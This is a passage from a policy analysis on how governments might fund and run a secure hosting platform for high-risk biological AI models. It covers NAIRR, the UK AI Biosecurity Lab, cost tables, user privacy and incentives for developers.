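NAIRR as a whole is now more secure. The pilot was due to expire in January 2026 but is becoming a permanent part of NSF's infrastructure (Kelley 2026, *The National Science Foundation is building out the government’s AI research infrastructure*). NSF has awarded $35 million over five years for an operations centre, which the San Diego Supercomputer Center will run with a partner in Texas. The centre's tasks include building a national portal, supporting users and connecting them with models and computers from public and private providers (Bruch 2026, *Strengthening America’s AI Ecosystem*).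 The pilot served about 900 research teams and educators in its first two and a half years.

The operations centre will receive $7 million a year, enough for more than three illustrative platforms, so the US government already pays for long-running shared services of this size. But neither NSF nor the San Diego centre mentioned NAIRR Secure when they announced the award, and it appears to have no public budget. Congress had not authorised a full-scale NAIRR when NSF invited bids for the centre, according to FedScoop's *NSF announces up to $35 million to stand up AI research resource*.

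The San Diego centre has relevant experience. In June it opened a secure environment for controlled health data, including genetic records, on one of its own computing clusters (Bruch, 2026, *SDSC System Launches Secure Environment for NIH Controlled Access Data Research*). NSF could plausibly ask the centre to add a small hosting service for high-risk biological models, though it would need extra money for reviewers and biosecurity specialists.

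Five years of the illustrative platform would cost $10 million, a small part of current American spending on research computing. In August NSF launched a $100 million programme for regional AI computing hubs, starting with ten (Bennet, 2026, *NSF Launches $100M Program to Expand Regional AI Research Infrastructure*). NSF has also announced $83 million for shared data systems.

### Federal data and the 2026 bill

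EBRC has since published a more detailed plan for managed access, but it covers data instead of models. In *Securing the U.S. Bioeconomy*, Judd (2026) proposes that Congress fund a pilot run by several national laboratories, perhaps led by Lawrence Berkeley. Agencies would keep control of their own datasets, and researchers would search them through one shared system.

Most of the data would be open to anyone who accepted standard terms. Access to more sensitive data would require a confirmed affiliation with a research institution or biotechnology company, and access to the riskiest data would also require further credentials, training and monitoring. Scientists would analyse sensitive data where it was stored instead of downloading it.

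Much of this would also work for hosted models. Judd wants a single agreement to standardise how researchers use data, tools and models across agencies. A platform could adopt that agreement and accept the pilot's user checks, which would save it some legal and review costs. Judd doesn't estimate the pilot's cost.

Judd also warns that gathering federal datasets without tiered controls would give attackers a single target. A platform that holds the most dangerous models from twenty laboratories would do the same. If the alternative is twenty poorly protected university servers, one well-guarded platform is probably better, but only if someone funds its security.

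A month after Judd's paper, members of both parties introduced the Web of Biological Data Act. The bill would direct the Secretary of Energy to create a single entry point to high-quality biological data, according to *Web of Biological Data Act of 2026* (2026) by NSCEB, a commission Congress set up to study biotechnology and national security. A national laboratory would have to start a pilot within a year. When Sherwood-Randall and colleagues listed the bill in August, no committee had amended or approved it, and neither chamber had voted on it.

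None of the other listed bills would create a host for biological design tools. The Cloud LAB Act comes closest on user checks, because it would require identity verification and logging for remotely operated laboratories.

### The Harvard recommendations

The Harvard study comes closest to proposing the platform itself. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues want the federal government to build central infrastructure for developers of biological AI tools, such as a secure service that hosts models behind an API, verifies users, monitors them in real time and restricts riskier uses. They draw heavily on the NTI framework and agree that developers lack the resources to do this themselves.

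They make three related recommendations:

- Congress should require binding national standards for classifying tools and controlling access, similar to the biosafety levels used in laboratories.
- Managed-access tools should keep logs that can reveal unusual use, and developers should have a procedure for responding, from human review to suspending the user or contacting the authorities.
- Federal agencies should set mandatory rules for releasing model weights, and developers of the most advanced design tools should document a risk assessment before release.

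The government would need to have a public host in place before it restricted the release of weights. Otherwise, a university group with a risky model might have to shelve it, as Curtis and colleagues feared. A free host would let the group comply at little cost.

Sherwood-Randall and colleagues also propose a much larger body, the National Institute for Bioresilience, which would train, test and run biological AI models on thousands of advanced processors. At $3 an hour each, a thousand H100 processors would cost $26 million a year, 13 times as much as the entire illustrative platform.

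The institute would not suit the level 4 virus model described at the start. Its open tier would serve universities and start-ups that work on pathogens without pandemic potential. Its restricted tier would handle the dangerous ones, but only government laboratories and specialised companies with security clearances could use it. Most vaccine researchers would fit neither tier, so the simpler API host suits the model better.

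The Harvard study's case for public money is largely historical. AlphaFold, for example, was trained on the Protein Data Bank, a collection of more than 200,000 protein structures that the United States and other countries have supported for five decades. This is good evidence that governments can sustain shared biological infrastructure. But the Protein Data Bank is open to everyone, so it provides little evidence about whether governments would run user checks well.

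### The UK AI Biosecurity Lab

On 24 October 2026, the United Kingdom announced the AI Biosecurity Lab, with £100 million of government funding and up to £200 million in commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic. The Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026) calls it the world's first dedicated AI biosecurity organisation.

The companies are contributing in kind rather than in cash. OpenAI's £100 million consists of computing and model credits, and it will also give the lab access to its strongest relevant models under the Rosalind Biodefense scheme. Anthropic's share, worth up to £100 million, is model credits, model access and technical support. Google DeepMind will collaborate on research and may offer access to its models, and the British company Basecamp Research will share its biological AI models and expertise.

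The lab will be an independent nonprofit with a scientific advisory committee. The government wants it to be autonomous enough to move as quickly as a company, and hopes philanthropists will add money later. The lab will work with public bodies responsible for human health, animal health and defence science, and will help the medicines regulator prepare for AI-designed drugs.

The lab's initial work is to detect emerging biological threats earlier and speed up the development of vaccines, treatments and other countermeasures. The announcement doesn't mention hosting outside developers' tools, so a university group shouldn't expect the lab to host its model.

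Stan (2026), in *UK funds £100m AI biosecurity lab with OpenAI and Anthropic*, noted that the government named no director, site or start date, and did not say over how many years it would spend the £100 million. Spread over five years, the money would provide £20 million a year, and the illustrative platform would use about 8% of it. Over ten years, the platform would use about 15% of the annual funding.

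The lab is still the clearest sign that a government will spend substantial money on AI and biosecurity together. It is part of a package of more than £600 million for AI security, which also includes £120 million for the AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models. If ministers later wanted a British host, the lab could probably run one for a small part of its budget, but ministers would have to widen its remit.

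### What credits can and can't buy

The difference between cash and credits matters more for a platform than for a research laboratory. Computing credits pay for processors. Model credits pay for the use of a company's own models, so a platform can't use them to run a university's virus model. OpenAI's £100 million combines the two, and the government hasn't said how much of each the lab will get.

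| Item (illustration) | Cost per year | What could replace cash |
|---|---|---|
| Computing | $210,240 | Computing credits, if the provider can isolate the models |
| Staff | $1,200,000 | Engineers on loan, for some of the posts |
| Manual user checks | $150,000 | Model credits for AI-assisted checks, with a person for difficult cases |
| Legal work, security and audits | $300,000 | Donated technical support, for some of the security work |

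Even if credits covered all the computing and user checks, the platform would still need $1.5 million a year in cash, or 81% of its budget. More credits wouldn't reduce that amount. At the illustrative rate of use, £100 million of computing credits (about $130 million) would last more than 600 years, but they couldn't pay for security engineers.

Anthropic's offer of technical support may therefore help a platform more than a larger sum in credits would, if the staff stay long enough to learn the system. The staff would also need rules on what they may see, since Anthropic might compete with the developers whose models they were protecting.

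Credits suit the UK lab better because it plans to use advanced AI in its own research. Training is particularly expensive. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues report that training the genome model Evo 2 took more than 2,000 H100s for two to three months and cost over $30 million. If OpenAI's whole contribution could be used for training, it would cover about four such models.

Public computing programmes can have the same limitation. If NAIRR gave a platform free time on a supercomputer, the platform would save about a tenth of its costs and would still need money for salaries.

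### Would foreign scientists use it?

Public programmes usually serve their own taxpayers first. The NAIRR pilot is for researchers based in the United States. The proposed biological database would be accessible to "American researchers and innovators" (Office of Senator Todd Young, *Young, Colleagues Introduce Bill to Make Biological Data a Strategic National Resource*, 2026). The bill directs officials to work with international partners and allies on making the database work well (Office of Rep. Van Epps, *Web of Biological Data Act*, 2026), but doesn't promise them access.

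Access to high-risk material may get harder. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues want Congress to authorise federal reviews of foreign access to dangerous biological datasets and export restrictions on the most sensitive ones. They justify public spending partly by citing competition with China, which is hard to reconcile with a service for vaccine researchers everywhere. If the same rules applied to models, a foreign researcher with a legitimate project could be denied access because of her nationality.

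Others might choose to stay away. The institute that Sherwood-Randall and colleagues propose would give universities access to models and also support defence research that includes designing harmful biological agents. A scientist in another country could reasonably hesitate to send unpublished virus data there, even if the two activities were kept apart. But the direct evidence for such reluctance is thin. It comes mainly from a few of Carter and Butchello's interviewees, and nobody appears to have surveyed likely users.

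### Would scientists identify themselves to a government?

American scientists may have their own reasons to be wary of a government platform. In July 2026 the Trump administration was considering rules that would let political appointees, instead of peer reviewers, choose which research proposals receive federal money. Kovac (2026) reported in *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research* that thousands of scientists objected. If those rules took effect, a researcher might worry that officials could see her requests to the platform and hold an unpopular subject against her when she next applied for a grant.

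Tiered access removes this worry for most people. The NTI framework requires no checks for hosted access to level 1 and 2 tools, and Judd would open most federal data to anyone who accepts the terms. But people who want high-risk tools would still have to identify themselves, and their research is the most likely to be controversial.

To protect users' privacy, the platform's operator could keep names and requests and give the government only totals, such as how many people had used each tool. Officials could see an individual's record only if the operator found signs of a planned attack or a court ordered its release. The funding agreement would have to include these limits, because a promise from the current staff wouldn't bind their successors. Complete privacy isn't possible, because a platform whose operator could never alert the police would lose much of its value as a safeguard.

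### Budgets that change with governments

In July, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told a congressional committee that total federal research funding would fall in 2027. He also promised $5 billion for AI in science. Committee members asked him about nearly $1 billion of NSF grants that the agency had held up, and he said he didn't know the details.

A platform for biological AI might benefit from these priorities. The illustrative platform would use 0.04% of the $5 billion each year. But priorities can change before a five-year agreement ends. According to AIBS's *Latest Public Policy Report* (2026), published in mid-November, the midterm elections had changed the outlook for science, and senators had only just released their research spending bills for 2027. FlyBase lost its grant more than three and a half years early.

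Governments could reduce this risk by paying in advance. A $50 million endowment, enough to run the platform at a 4% payout, would take 1% of the $5 billion. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues suggest a similar trust fund for disease monitoring, with money for several years and automatic increases in an emergency. Legislators may resist, because making the fund hard for later governments to cut also makes it hard to redirect if the platform fails.

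### An operator at arm's length

Governments can pay for a service without running it. NSF pays for the NAIRR operations centre, but two universities will run it. The UK lab will be an independent nonprofit. A similar body could run a platform under a public contract, with its own board, foreign members and control of the user records. This arrangement would address much of the concern about trust and let the operator hire people on terms a government department might not be able to offer.

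Government funding can be cancelled even when it goes through a university, as happened with FlyBase's grant. A scientist who trusts the operator of shared biosecurity infrastructure would still lose access to it if the government stopped paying.

### Several governments, one host or many

Funding shared by several governments would be harder for any one of them to cut off. If three split the cost of the illustrative platform equally, each would pay about $667,000 a year. If one left, the platform would lose a third of its income but would probably survive. CEPI already raises money from several governments, so the arrangement doesn't need a new kind of institution.

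Each country could instead have its own host. Scientists could then use one they trusted, and no single government could close them all. But about $1.5 million of the platform's annual cost is fixed, so three hosts serving the same 2,000 users between them would cost about $4.9 million a year, $3 million more than one.

Separate hosts also make security harder. Each copy of a model's weights is another target for theft, and an applicant rejected by one host can apply to another. Countries could divide the dangerous models among their hosts instead of copying them, accept one another's user checks and share a list of banned users. They would then need to agree on who should get access, which is difficult if one government distrusts another's universities.

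A cheaper compromise would be one main host and an encrypted backup in a second country, with an agreement that the second operator takes over if the first loses its funding. Microsoft's arrangement with IBBIS includes a successor organisation for the same reason.

### Free hosting in return for safeguards

Governments can offer developers incentives as well as restrict them. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues propose that organisations that adopt strong safeguards receive tax credits, preference in government purchasing, protection from some liability and priority access to federal test facilities. Free hosting would be a similar incentive. A university group would agree to a risk assessment and keep its model's weights private, and in return the platform would run the model and support its users.

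Each of the twenty laboratories would receive about $93,000 worth of service a year. But open release costs a laboratory almost nothing, so free hosting would mainly attract developers who already wanted safeguards or more users. It might not persuade a group that expects open release to bring more citations.

Free computing for training would be a stronger incentive. A laboratory that needs millions of dollars of processor time has much more reason to accept conditions than one that has already finished its model. NSF could require applicants who want to train a biological model on NAIRR to assess the risks first, and to use the public host if the model turned out to be at level 3 or 4. Rivera notes that safeguards added before release are likely to be the most robust for open models. A condition on computing time would apply before anyone outside the laboratory has the weights. It would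 miss groups that train small models on their own machines, and some of those models may also be dangerous.
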